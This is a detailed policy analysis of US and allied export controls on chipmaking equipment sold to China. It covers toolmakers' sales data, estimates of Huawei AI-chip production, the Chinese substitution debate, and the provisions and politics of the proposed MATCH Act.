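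Listing the two companies also does nothing about the tools they have already delivered, and SMIC could turn to another intermediary. Patel and colleagues argue that Chinese companies can set up shell companies faster than Washington can list them.

### The evidence on linked SMIC buildings

The strongest published claim of diversion between neighbouring fabs concerns a wafer bridge connecting two SMIC fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, one fab is on the Entity List and works on advanced chips for AI, while the other can import many tools because it supposedly runs only older processes. They call the two buildings "effectively one fab".

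The analysts' physical description of the bridge between the fabs is specific enough for others to check against satellite images. Their evidence that SMIC uses the bridge for diversion is much weaker. They document no tool or wafer that crossed it, and instead ask whether readers believe that the fabs share nothing. A foundry might also build such a bridge to balance work between two older lines. The analysts were arguing for tighter controls, and they treat the opportunity to share tools almost as proof that SMIC does so.

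Later references add little evidence. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, mentioned the bridge in a letter to Raimondo that Tom's Hardware covered. He cited "a recent report", probably the SemiAnalysis article, so his letter is not independent confirmation. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Says Banned Chipmaking Equipment Still Ends Up in China* reports a congressional commission's finding that Chinese chipmakers still obtain restricted American tools through loopholes. Its example is SMIC's 7 nm production, which may have relied on lawfully bought tools.

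BIS's rule on linked buildings applies to new sales whether or not wafers cross the bridge between them. Investigators would need the track's records or the toolmakers' service logs to establish which wafers the tools already in the older building have processed.

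## Measuring what the cut-offs have changed

Enforcement cases show where particular machines went, but judging the cut-offs requires figures for the whole industry. The cut-offs could succeed by making Chinese foundries produce fewer advanced chips, reach each new node later, or spend more on every chip. Estimates of AI-chip production provide evidence about output, and chip teardowns with known dates provide evidence about timing. There is no public measure of cost per chip, because it depends on yields, which SMIC does not publish.

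Toolmakers' sales are the most detailed data available, but they measure Chinese fabs' purchases rather than their output. Washington wanted to preserve the trade in tools for older chips, so record sales to China could mean either that the policy was working as designed or that advanced fabs were still getting tools.

### Toolmakers' sales to China

The fullest figures are in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published in October 2025. The committee's staff obtained sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. The five companies sold $38 billion of tools and services to China in their 2024 financial years, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China accounted for 39 per cent of their revenue, up from about 25 per cent.

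*Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, divides the 2024 sales by country. The three American companies sold more than $20 billion, ASML more than $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron more than $5.5 billion. The $38 billion is a fair guide to China's tool imports, although it includes servicing and leaves out smaller toolmakers.

The table gives China revenue in billions of dollars. Applied's financial year ends in late October and Lam's in late June.

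| Financial year | Applied Materials | Lam Research | All five toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 5.1 | – |
| 2022 | 7.3 | – | About 23 |
| 2023 | 7.2 | About 4.4 | – |
| 2024 | 10.1 | About 6.3 | 38 |
| 2025 | 8.5 | 6.2 | – |

Applied Materials' 2022 and 2023 figures combine the China shares in Bullfincher's *Revenue breakdown by Products & Services* with the total revenue in edgar.tools' *APPLIED MATERIALS INC /DE*. The company reports the 2024 and 2025 figures. Lam's 2021 and 2025 figures come from OpenCapital's *Geographic · Revenue*, and the two figures between them are calculated from percentages the committee published.

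Applied Materials' China revenue barely changed in its 2023 financial year, the first full year under the 16/14 nm rule, and rose by 40 per cent the next year. Applied therefore gained more new business elsewhere in the Chinese market than any it lost because of the rule.

Applied's China revenue fell by 16 per cent in 2025, to $8.5 billion. China's share of its total revenue peaked at 45 per cent in the first quarter of the 2024 financial year and fell to 29 per cent by the last quarter of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Applied Materials Stock Fell Over 4% After Hours Despite Q4 Beat*. The company attributes part of the fall to export controls. It estimates that restrictions affected the equivalent of about 10 per cent of the China market in the 2024 financial year and more than twice as much in 2025, TrendForce reports. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said that it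 could no longer supply China's memory makers or mature-node fabs, though he can't have meant all of them, given its remaining sales there.

Lam's China revenue, by contrast, was almost flat in the 2025 financial year and then grew, reaching $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 36 per cent more than a year earlier. In the quarter to June, China provided 26 per cent of revenue (Lam Research, 2026). Associated Press' *Lam Research* (2026) reports total revenue of $6.72 billion for that quarter, so China revenue was about $1.7 billion. Over those two quarters, Lam sold to China at an annual rate of about $7.5 billion, more than in any year in the table. China's share of Lam's revenue fell only because sales elsewhere grew faster, so a falling share is poor evidence that controls are cutting China off.

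### Sales to restricted companies

The House Select Committee on the CCP also separated sales to "restricted" Chinese companies from the rest. Restricted companies are those on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that limits American investment or on a Pentagon list of military companies, along with their known affiliates. The committee divided sales by company, not by node, so SMIC's car-chip lines count as restricted and an unlisted company counts as unrestricted whatever it makes. None of the published figures separates older-node fabs from advanced ones.

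In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were restricted at the time, 56 per cent less than in 2022. ASML sold $2.98 billion to such companies and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion, and their combined sales to this group had more than tripled. A footnote in the committee's report contradicts the American fall, describing those sales as "roughly steady", with growth of 16 per cent over two years. The fall is more believable because it matches the committee's separate finding that these sales dropped from 3.4 to 1.5 per cent of the three toolmakers' worldwide revenue. But Applied's data include some sales made before the customer was listed, so the figure isn't exact.

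McGuire cites the tripling of ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies as evidence that allied companies took business that American companies had to give up. He adds that the two companies' total China revenue grew by only 50 per cent over the same period, but he misreads the committee's figure, which is the rise in the share of that revenue that came from restricted companies. If that share rose by half while the sales tripled, total China revenue must have roughly doubled. The allied companies' sales to restricted companies therefore grew during a general boom, and some of that growth would probably have happened without American controls.

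Lam's sales are the most revealing because the committee gives enough percentages to divide them into three groups.

| Status of Lam's Chinese customers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted at the time of sale | About $1.3 billion | About $0.4 billion |
| Restricted afterwards, by February 2025 | About $0.4 billion | About $3.3 billion |
| Not restricted by February 2025 | About $2.7 billion | About $2.6 billion |

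The first row suggests that listing a company reduces what an American toolmaker sells to it, and the second suggests that other Chinese companies soon bought more than enough to make up the difference. The committee's figure of a $2 billion increase is the net change after subtracting the $900 million fall in the first row. Sales to companies that Washington had not yet restricted, but soon would, rose by nearly $3 billion.

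The committee suspects that Lam redirected sales to substitutes for its restricted customers, but does not accuse the company of breaking the law. The committee names SwaySure, PST and SiEn, three companies with links to Huawei that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024, as top customers of all five toolmakers. These companies may also have been equipping new fabs and would have needed tools whatever happened to SMIC. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing which tools each fab bought and how it used them.

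Some of the American sales to restricted companies were licensed. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker made 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22 and returned 32 without action, and 32 were still pending when the committee saw the data. A second toolmaker obtained 39 approvals from 66 applications. These rates of 56 and 59 per cent are well below the 91 per cent of SMIC applications that BIS approved in 2020 and 2021. The comparison is rough, because the later totals include pending cases and come from only two companies.

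### Stockpiling before new rules

Chinese fabs' purchases of lithography machines are the clearest sign of stockpiling. China bought 26 per cent of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. McGuire puts the 2024 purchases at 90 machines, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

After the Dutch licence requirement of late 2023, China's orders for ASML's newest immersion scanners, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which most Chinese fabs could still buy, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the buyers said these machines were for older-node fabs. A small 7 nm line needs fewer than ten immersion scanners, so using even a tenth of the 90 machines China bought in 2024 to make advanced chips could greatly increase their output.

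Stockpiling explains only part of the surge. Some toolmakers told the committee that they shipped older Chinese orders from 2021 and 2022 when customers outside China cut their spending in 2023. China's share of ASML's dry scanners supports this explanation, because it rose from 36 to 64 per cent between 2022 and 2024 even though the Dutch rules were aimed mainly at immersion machines. China was probably expanding its older-node production and buying ahead of the rules at the same time.

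China's share of ASML's revenue then fell from 36 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Fabs buying early would lead to such a fall, but so would ASML's backlog running out. Early buying also makes sales in any single year a bad measure of a new rule, because it raises sales beforehand and lowers them afterwards, which makes the rule look more effective than it was.

### AI chips and the gap between generations

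AI processors are the advanced chips Washington cares about most, so the number China makes is a better measure of the export controls' success than tool sales. Analysts usually count Huawei's Ascend processors, especially the 910C. The House Select Committee on the CCP compiles three estimates for 2025, all made before the year ended.

| First source | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|
| US government assessment, given at a House hearing in June 2025 | No more than 200,000 |
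| *Financial Times*, February 2025 | 100,000 of the 910C and 300,000 of the weaker 910B |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 800,000 of the 910C |

The committee counts each 910B as half a 910C, which makes the newspaper's figures equivalent to 250,000 910C chips. SemiAnalysis' estimate is the latest and by far the highest. It depends on stockpiles, and SemiAnalysis expects production to drop to around 300,000 in 2026 if China's output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) remains the bottleneck. HBM is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside an AI processor to feed it data quickly. By these numbers, about 500,000 of the 800,000 chips, or more than 60 per cent, depended on supplies that China could not yet replace.

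The committee describes the stockpile as "HBM wafers" from a foundry's possible violation of export controls. But foundries make processors, not HBM, and the title of the SemiAnalysis article refers to "die banks" and continued production by TSMC. The committee probably confused a stockpile of memory with one of processor dies made in Taiwan. It does not say how many of the 800,000 chips contained foreign dies, so the estimate does not measure SMIC's output, and processors assembled in China from Taiwanese dies and imported memory are not evidence of the effect of limiting Chinese fabs' tools.

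The committee cites a forecast that US companies would produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Even the high estimate for China, 800,000, would be less than 6 per cent of that number, and 200,000 would be about 1.4 per cent. The gap in computing power is wider still, because a 910C performs up to 800 trillion 16-bit calculations a second and Nvidia's B100 performs 1,750 trillion.

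McGuire estimates that China's best logic process was two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three behind by November 2025. He puts the most advanced node at which China has enough capacity five generations behind. SMIC's N+3 process, which appeared in a phone at about the time he testified, narrows the gap a little. McGuire helped develop export controls at the White House and argues for tightening them, but his estimate fits the teardowns. It is weaker evidence of what caused the gap, because the lack of EUV machines also slows progress most below 7 nm. A foundry denied only those machines might show much the same delay.

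According to figures McGuire cites, China's share of the world's chips at 28 nm and older was 34 per cent in 2023 and was projected to reach 47 per cent by 2027. In advanced logic, the committee puts Chinese companies' share in the low single digits. This contrast is consistent with the cut-offs restricting advanced chips as intended. But China was also subsidising older chips and found them easier to make, so the contrast alone doesn't prove that the cut-offs had this effect.

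### Whether the controls speed up Chinese substitution

Opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls push Chinese fabs to buy Chinese tools. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market did rise from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, and their world share rose from 1.3 to 3.2 per cent.

Progress has been uneven across types of tool:

- In lithography, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that China had no commercially viable DUV or EUV machine. Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the toolmaker SiCarrier, had reportedly built a DUV prototype that SMIC was testing.
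- In etching, another SiCarrier subsidiary appears to make tools, and the committee notes that most Chinese gains have come outside lithography.
- In inspection and measurement, McGuire says that the five big toolmakers have the whole market for the most advanced machines.

By one estimate, a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no finer than 90 nm. Chinese toolmakers also buy many of their components from Japan and the United States, so Chinese-made machines can still depend on foreign suppliers.

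China wanted to make its own chipmaking tools well before the node thresholds. A government advisory committee's roadmap of October 2015 set targets of producing DUV immersion scanners domestically by 2025 and EUV scanners by 2030. The state's main chip investment fund raised $52 billion in its 2014 and 2019 rounds, before SMIC was on the Entity List. The committee concludes that limiting sales will not change Beijing's goals because Beijing already gives them such high priority.

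That is a good answer to the claim that controls created the policy, but not to the claim that they sped it up. A government can want its foundries to use Chinese tools for years while they keep buying American ones, because an untested machine can spoil wafers. Once a foundry fears losing its American supplier, it has a reason to accept that risk and help a Chinese toolmaker improve. The committee accepts part of this argument when it warns that narrow controls create "a market opening" for Chinese toolmakers.

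The market-share figures don't show how much of the growth is due to the controls. The rise from 6 to 14 per cent began around the time of SMIC's listing, but state funding was also growing. Foreign sales to China rose sharply in 2024 too, so substitution and dependence on imports can increase together when the whole market is expanding. The missed 2025 target for immersion scanners suggests that, at least in lithography, neither subsidies nor fear of losing access has yet overcome the technical difficulty.

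### Whether lost sales reduce research

Toolmakers and some Commerce officials have long warned that lost sales in China would leave American companies with less to spend on research. Applied's 2025 accounts are a useful test because its China revenue fell by $1.6 billion that year.

| Applied Materials, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from China | 10,117 | 8,529 | −16% |
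| Total revenue | 27,176 | 28,368 | +4% |
| Research, development and engineering | 3,233 | 3,570 | +10% |

Research spending rose because sales elsewhere more than replaced the lost sales. Revenue from Taiwan grew by 71 per cent and revenue from Korea by 25 per cent. Applied Materials also spent $4.9 billion buying back its shares, more than its research budget, so a shortage of cash did not limit its research. Applied Materials (2026) reported record revenue of $9.12 billion for the quarter to July 2026, 25 per cent more than a year earlier.

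The industry can still argue that research would have grown faster without the controls. If restrictions closed a fifth of the China market in 2025, and Applied would have had the same share of that fifth as it had of the rest, then as a rough estimate it lost $2.1 billion in sales. Applied spends 12.6 per cent of revenue on research, so at that rate the lost sales would have added about $270 million, or 7 or 8 per cent, to its research budget. A loss of that size would matter more in a downturn, when Taiwanese and Korean customers were not racing to build factories for AI chips.

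Toolmakers have also been less worried when speaking to investors. In 2022 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told them that if customers did not invest in China, "they'll move that investment to where they can do it". ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, likewise expected fabs to be built elsewhere. Executives have reason to reassure investors and to alarm regulators, but sales since then have mostly matched what they told investors. The complaint still holds when a Chinese fab buys from Tokyo Electron instead of Applied, because the investment stays in China and the American company loses the sale.

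### Why no figure isolates the node line

The node thresholds have always operated alongside other restrictions. The Dutch block on EUV sales came before them, and SMIC's addition to the US Entity List, the allied restrictions of 2023 and the wider US rules of December 2024 mostly affect the same few advanced fabs as the thresholds.

Comparing sales of ordinary etchers to 14 nm and 28 nm fabs before and after October 2022 would not isolate the effect of the node threshold. SMIC was then the only Chinese-owned foundry making 14 nm chips, and its suppliers already needed licences because it was on the Entity List. The comparison would rest on that one company, and if sales fell only at 14 nm, either the threshold or the listing could be the cause. Including TSMC's 16 nm fab in China would not help, since officials presume approval for its suppliers' applications.

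Memory chips offer a slightly better test. The House Select Committee on the CCP identifies CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, as the one major company that makes advanced chips but is not on the Entity List. A change in its purchases of ordinary American tools after October 2022 would reflect the fab rule rather than an Entity List designation. However, this would test the DRAM threshold rather than the 16/14 nm one, and toolmakers' sales to individual customers are not public.

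Economists have mostly studied listings instead, because each has an exact date and a named target. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls with unaffected companies, before and after the controls. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not target, and the study found no sign that they gained replacements at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what the market would predict, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also declined.

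The study covers many industries, so its averages may not apply to toolmakers, which did find other customers once demand for AI chips grew rapidly. A fall in share prices also measures what investors expected when a control was announced. Lam's investors in 2022 could not have known that the company's China sales would be higher four years later.

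## Replacing the node line with bans by tool, company or country

Regulators could keep the 16/14 nm fab test, raise its threshold to 28 nm, or replace it with either a ban on certain tools for all of China or a ban on all supplies to certain companies. During 2026 Congress worked on the MATCH Act, a bill that combines the tool and company bans but keeps the node test for some fabs.

### Four designs

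Keeping the present test restricts trade the least, because toolmakers can keep supplying older fabs. But it depends on suppliers knowing what each building makes, and it limits American companies more than their rivals. McGuire says SMIC South, which he calls China's most advanced fab, is cut off from all American technology but still receives tools and maintenance from allied countries.

A country-wide tool ban applies regardless of a fab's node or owner, and it removes the risk that a buyer will move a new machine after delivery. It also affects older chips, because the same immersion scanner prints both 28 nm and 7 nm chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (December 2026).

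A ban on sales also leaves the machines already in China running. The same article cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than double the number at the end of 2023. If most of these are immersion machines, about a sixth of them could make 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, though this would mean making fewer car chips. Supporters of a tool ban therefore also want to restrict servicing.

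Banning all sales to named companies would also remove the need to determine which node a line makes. SMIC, for example, could not buy a pump for any of its lines, whatever it said the line made. Most of SMIC's output comes from older nodes, so the ban would mostly affect ordinary production. Officials would also need to track who owns and controls each buyer, and Lam's 2024 sales suggest that companies can be listed long after they buy equipment.

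Moving the fab test to 28 nm would cover Hua Hong's most advanced advertised processes and much more of SMIC. It would also remove the easiest way to disguise advanced work, which is to call it 28 nm production. McGuire lists new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are publicly described as 28 nm projects and claims, without giving evidence, that they are pushing well below that node. But a 28 nm test would be harder to check. The present line is easy to check because the type of transistor visibly changes there. Chips at 28 and 40 nm both use planar transistors, so inspectors would have to measure pitches and agree on where one node ends.

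The type of scanner a fab orders would be some evidence of the node it plans to make. A dry scanner can print lines about 116 nm apart, which is fine enough for the 130 nm spacing of a 65 nm process, so a fab that claimed to make 65 nm chips would struggle to explain an order for an immersion machine. But foundries have used immersion at 40 nm, so a dishonest buyer would presumably claim that node instead.

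| Design | What officials must verify | How a buyer could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 16/14 nm fab test | What each building makes, now and after delivery | Declare 28 nm, then convert the line or move the tool |
| Ban named tools for all of China | The machine's specifications and final destination | Reassign machines already in China, smuggle, or buy Chinese tools |
| Deny everything to named companies | Who owns, controls or directs the buyer | Buy through new or unlisted companies |
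| Move the fab test to 28 nm | What each building makes, without a change of transistor to look for | Declare 40 nm |

### McGuire's case for country-wide controls

In his November 2025 testimony, McGuire argued that only country-wide restrictions can keep up with Chinese construction and handle the complexity of Chinese corporate ownership. He proposed two ways to choose which tools to restrict, both with a policy of denying licences.

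The wider option covers every machine that can process 300 mm wafers. Advanced fabs use only that size, so the rule would reach all the equipment they need. But most fabs at 90 nm and below also use 300 mm wafers, so the effective cut-off would be close to 90 nm. McGuire regards this as an advantage because it roughly matches the limit of China's own tools and would slow China's growth in older chips, where he expects Beijing to use a dominant position against its customers.

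His narrower option covers the machines in ECCNs 3B993 and 3B994, which BIS restricts only for certain buyers and fabs. It would not cover the imaginary etcher from earlier sections, which is an ordinary 3B991 machine. If that etcher takes 300 mm wafers, the first option would block it for every fab in China, including one that makes chips for washing machines.

McGuire is right that both rules would be easier to apply than a fab test, since an exporter knows what size of wafer its machine takes. He also has good evidence that company lists leave gaps, since several SMIC subsidiaries, including SMIC Tianjin, have more lenient licensing terms than their parent. He says little about how the rules would affect carmakers and other buyers of older chips, who would need new suppliers outside China before the existing ones stopped growing.

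To get allies to cooperate, McGuire proposes suspending the exemption that 33 countries have from US rules on foreign-made tools, then restoring it for each country that fully matches American controls. He compares this to the coalition against Russia in 2022. As evidence that such rules work, he notes that American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs slowed in the three months after BIS extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024. But that is a short period, and sales would also have slowed if buyers had stocked up in advance.

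### What the MATCH Act would restrict

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 2 April. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim led the Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced on 13 April. Baumgartner then offered a full replacement for the House text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April.

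| | House and Senate bills as introduced | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion scanners | All | All, by way of ECCN 3B993 |
| Other tools picked out by type | Cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition, through-silicon via tools | None beyond the existing control lists |
| Companies covered at any node | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, Chinese toolmakers, and their affiliates and partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where US rules already restrict them; Chinese toolmakers |
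| Export licences | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Policy of denial | Licence required |
| Expiry | Five years (House); none (Senate) | Five years |

The substitute version of the MATCH Act is milder in several places and would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, treats the House and Senate versions as identical in substance and the controls as nearly permanent, neither of which is true of the substitute.

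All versions start with a general test that requires officials to restrict a tool or component across China if no country of concern makes a comparable one in high volume. Section 744.23 already makes a similar allowance for equivalent foreign-made tools. The Senate bill defines the test most precisely. For a tool to avoid restriction under this test, Chinese production would have to be large enough to meet 75 per cent of demand from countries of concern, and leading chipmakers elsewhere would have to be at least as willing to choose the Chinese machine as the market leader's.

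Few Chinese tools would pass. The broker Bernstein, cited in the Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese suppliers have just over a quarter of their home market. Ordinary etchers are a borderline case. ChinaTalk rates Chinese etching and deposition tools as at or near the level needed for advanced production, but doubts that Chinese companies could quickly make enough of them. Under the Senate's definition, such a shortage alone would be enough to restrict foreign etchers throughout China. The House substitute gives no percentage, so officials would have more discretion.

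The bill gives officials no such choice for immersion scanners. The introduced versions list all of them. The House substitute removes one condition from the existing 3B993 entry for scanners, apparently the limit on overlay, so that the entry covers machines that can print features of 45 nm or less. At the physical limit of the resolution formula (k₁ of 0.25), a dry scanner reaches 52 nm and a leading immersion scanner 36 nm. The 45 nm limit therefore separates dry from immersion machines, and nobody has to decide which node a scanner is for. Listed scanners would face a presumption of denial rather than an absolute ban.

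The most visible concession on tools was on etching. The substitute no longer lists cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and matter mostly for NAND flash. It also no longer lists the tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in stacked memory. The second omission may matter more for AI, because China needs these connections to produce high-bandwidth memory. Officials could still restrict both kinds of machine if they found that China had no equivalent, and some may already be in the lists that the substitute adopts.

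### Where the node test survives

Besides its country-wide list, the bill would block almost all foreign supplies to certain facilities, including fabs that make "advanced-node integrated circuits" as defined in section 772.1 of the EAR. The 16/14 nm line would thus become part of a statute.

The House substitute uses the EAR's definition as it stood on 1 January 2026. BIS could later change that definition for its own licensing, but the statutory one would stay the same until it expired or Congress amended it. The introduced versions have no such date and would presumably follow BIS's changes.

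The node test matters more for some companies than for others. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original bill would restrict five chip companies by statute. Those restrictions would apply regardless of the node at a particular fab. The House substitute drops Huawei and Hua Hong and identifies the other three only by reference to a 2022 law. Hua Hong's fabs would then be covered only if they made advanced chips, so officials would again have to establish what Fab 6 was making.

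SMIC presents a similar difficulty. The substitute covers the facilities of a company described in the 2022 law if US end-user or end-use controls restricted the company on 1 January 2026. An unlisted SMIC subsidiary could argue that it was not restricted on that date, in which case the node of its fab would matter again. The introduced versions close this gap by covering affiliates, successors and even research partners, but officials would have to trace all those relationships.

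### The deadline for allies

Under the House substitute, officials would have 90 days after enactment to list the key tools and fabs, and would report on their diplomacy after 120 days. By day 240, they would have to certify that all allied supplier countries had adopted equivalent controls or give Congress a list of those that had not. If the bill became law in mid-December 2026, the 240-day deadline would fall in mid-August 2027, or in mid-October with the full extension.

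Commerce would then apply US controls to the equipment itself for any country on the list. The substitute would let it remove the current exemptions for allies, restrict the American components inside foreign machines, or claim jurisdiction over the machines directly. BIS would also send is-informed letters to the chief executives of the companies concerned. The US could lift its controls if the country later adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own.

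The Senate bill makes it easier for an administration to avoid acting against an ally's exports. Commerce could act only after officials certified that diplomacy was exhausted and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. Officials who did not want a quarrel with The Hague could decline to certify the second point. In the House versions, US controls follow automatically unless every ally has complied, so the choice between the two texts affects the Netherlands at least as much as the number of days does.

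### Progress towards enactment

The bill has moved mainly as an attachment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, a conservative commentator who opposes the measure, gives the House committee vote as 36–8. Baumgartner filed the text as an amendment to the House's defence bill in June. The House passed that bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026), before negotiators from the two chambers prepared their own version.

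On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the MATCH Act in the negotiated bill. Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported. Her sources described the changes as minimal, except that companies would need US permission for servicing instead of being banned from it outright.

The MATCH Act had good prospects at that point, but the negotiated text had not been released and both chambers still had to vote on it. The softer servicing rule matches the House substitute, as does the eight-month deadline described in the Hindustan Times. This suggests that negotiators worked from the House version, but until the text is public, nobody outside the talks can say whether Hua Hong and Huawei are back in it.

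### Objections from the Netherlands and ASML

*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, said in Beijing on 25 November that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. The Netherlands already licenses exports of some immersion machines and objects to Congress setting the terms for the rest. Amuse on X reports that the Dutch trade minister would ask the Trump administration not to enforce the law if it passed, and that the European Union also objects.

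The sponsors reply that allies have already had the opportunity to act. Congress would still let the Dutch write their own rules, provided these had the same practical effect. McGuire, who supports extraterritorial controls, says significant gaps remain after many years of negotiation. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, also presents the deadline as the way to close the gaps.

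ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival technology. The company also has a lot of revenue at stake, as it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025.

Sponsors answer that the bill concentrates on "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot build for itself, a phrase used in both *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) and the Senate Democrats' announcement. McGuire supports this by citing ASML's chief executive, who said China is 10 to 15 years from matching the company. But that estimate covered ASML's most advanced machines, which China already cannot buy. The bill mainly adds older DUV scanners, and SMIC was reportedly testing a Chinese prototype of one in 2025. Dassen's warning is therefore more plausible for the machines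 the bill would newly restrict than for ASML's most advanced ones.

### Japanese and Korean companies

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Japanese lithography makers Nikon and Canon, along with ASML, as primary targets of the bill. Tokyo Electron, also Japanese, may have more to lose. It sells etching and deposition machines, for which Chinese substitutes are closest, so a fab cut off from them could replace some, though it could not replace a scanner. Tokyo Electron would lose the sales, and the United States would gain relatively little.

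Representative John Moolenaar has told toolmakers that the bill will "create a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers", according to MeriTalk. American companies have already lost this business at advanced fabs, so equal treatment looks fair to them, but to Tokyo Electron it looks like having to share a competitor's loss.

A country-wide ban would affect Korean companies mostly as owners of fabs. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China, and a strict ban would stop them replacing their machines there. All versions of the bill exempt existing fabs whose owner and ultimate parent are headquartered outside the countries of concern. The exemption does not cover new fabs, and an existing fab would lose it if it were sold to a Chinese company. South Korea would also have to match the controls if its toolmakers produced any of the key equipment.

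### American industry and the president's discretion

The National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and the chip-equipment association SEMI wrote to Senate leaders on 16 October. According to Amuse on X's summary of the letter, they warned that technical definitions in a statute go out of date and that rigid rules would damage cooperation with allies and encourage Chinese substitutes.

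The House substitute partly addresses the first complaint with an annual review of the tool list and an expiry date. But the machines in 3B001 and 3B002 as of January 2026 stay on the list whatever the reviews find. Overlay limits and similar figures become outdated quickly, so some tools could remain restricted after Chinese companies had learned to make them. On cooperation, the substitute states that nothing in it directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match in practice. That protects American toolmakers from facing controls alone, although it fits awkwardly with another clause that requires new US rules by day 240.

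Amuse on X makes a different argument, that the bill would weaken the president as a negotiator. The Dutch might offer, for example, to stop servicing their best scanners at several advanced fabs at once in return for continued licensing at older ones. A president might reasonably prefer that to a broader ban that took longer to work, but under the bill he could accept only if the offer had the same practical effect as American controls. As a real case, the article cites the affiliates rule, which Washington suspended in 2025 in exchange for Chinese concessions on rare earths.

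Supporters think a fixed deadline makes the threat credible, because allies have been able to wait for US officials to change their minds. The affiliates rule also supports their case, since it shows that an administration may trade a control away. The disagreement is mainly about whether to trust the executive to use its discretion against China, and many of the bill's sponsors in both parties evidently do not.

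The White House reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. DUV immersion scanners are used to make both advanced and older chips, so under that limit officials would again have to determine which fab a scanner was going to and what that fab made. The country-wide ban was designed to avoid this problem.

### Beijing's objection

Beijing condemned the plan to add the chip measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint is self-interested but has some merit. China makes two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, so halting its expansion would have some effect on prices. Older memory chips are also expected to suffer, according to the Hindustan Times article, just when the industry is relying on new Chinese supply to bring prices down.

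McGuire draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. He argues that if China becomes the main source of older chips, it can interrupt supplies at will, so other countries should slow its expansion now. His argument supports investment in fabs elsewhere at least as well as it supports a tool ban. The ban would reduce Chinese supply long before new fabs could make up the loss, because a fab takes years to build.

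China can also retaliate, for example by bringing back the rare-earth restrictions it suspended in 2025.

### Could Chinese engineers keep the tools running?

The servicing provisions could affect current production, whereas a ban on new machines only limits growth. The bill defines servicing to include installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to adjust machines and change parts. McGuire believes China probably could not keep its DUV machines working without ASML's help, and ChinaTalk cites experts who think every unserviced tool would be unusable within a year.

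But most of those staff are Chinese. ChinaTalk argues that they would stay in China if their employers left, and that fabs or local contractors could hire them at higher pay. ASML sends some specialists from abroad for particular jobs, but routine maintenance would continue. Lithos Graphein, a lithography veteran who writes under a pseudonym, warns in the Hindustan Times that a servicing ban could let the Chinese lithography company Shanghai Aishengna take over the work, hire ASML's local staff and dismantle the machines to learn from them.

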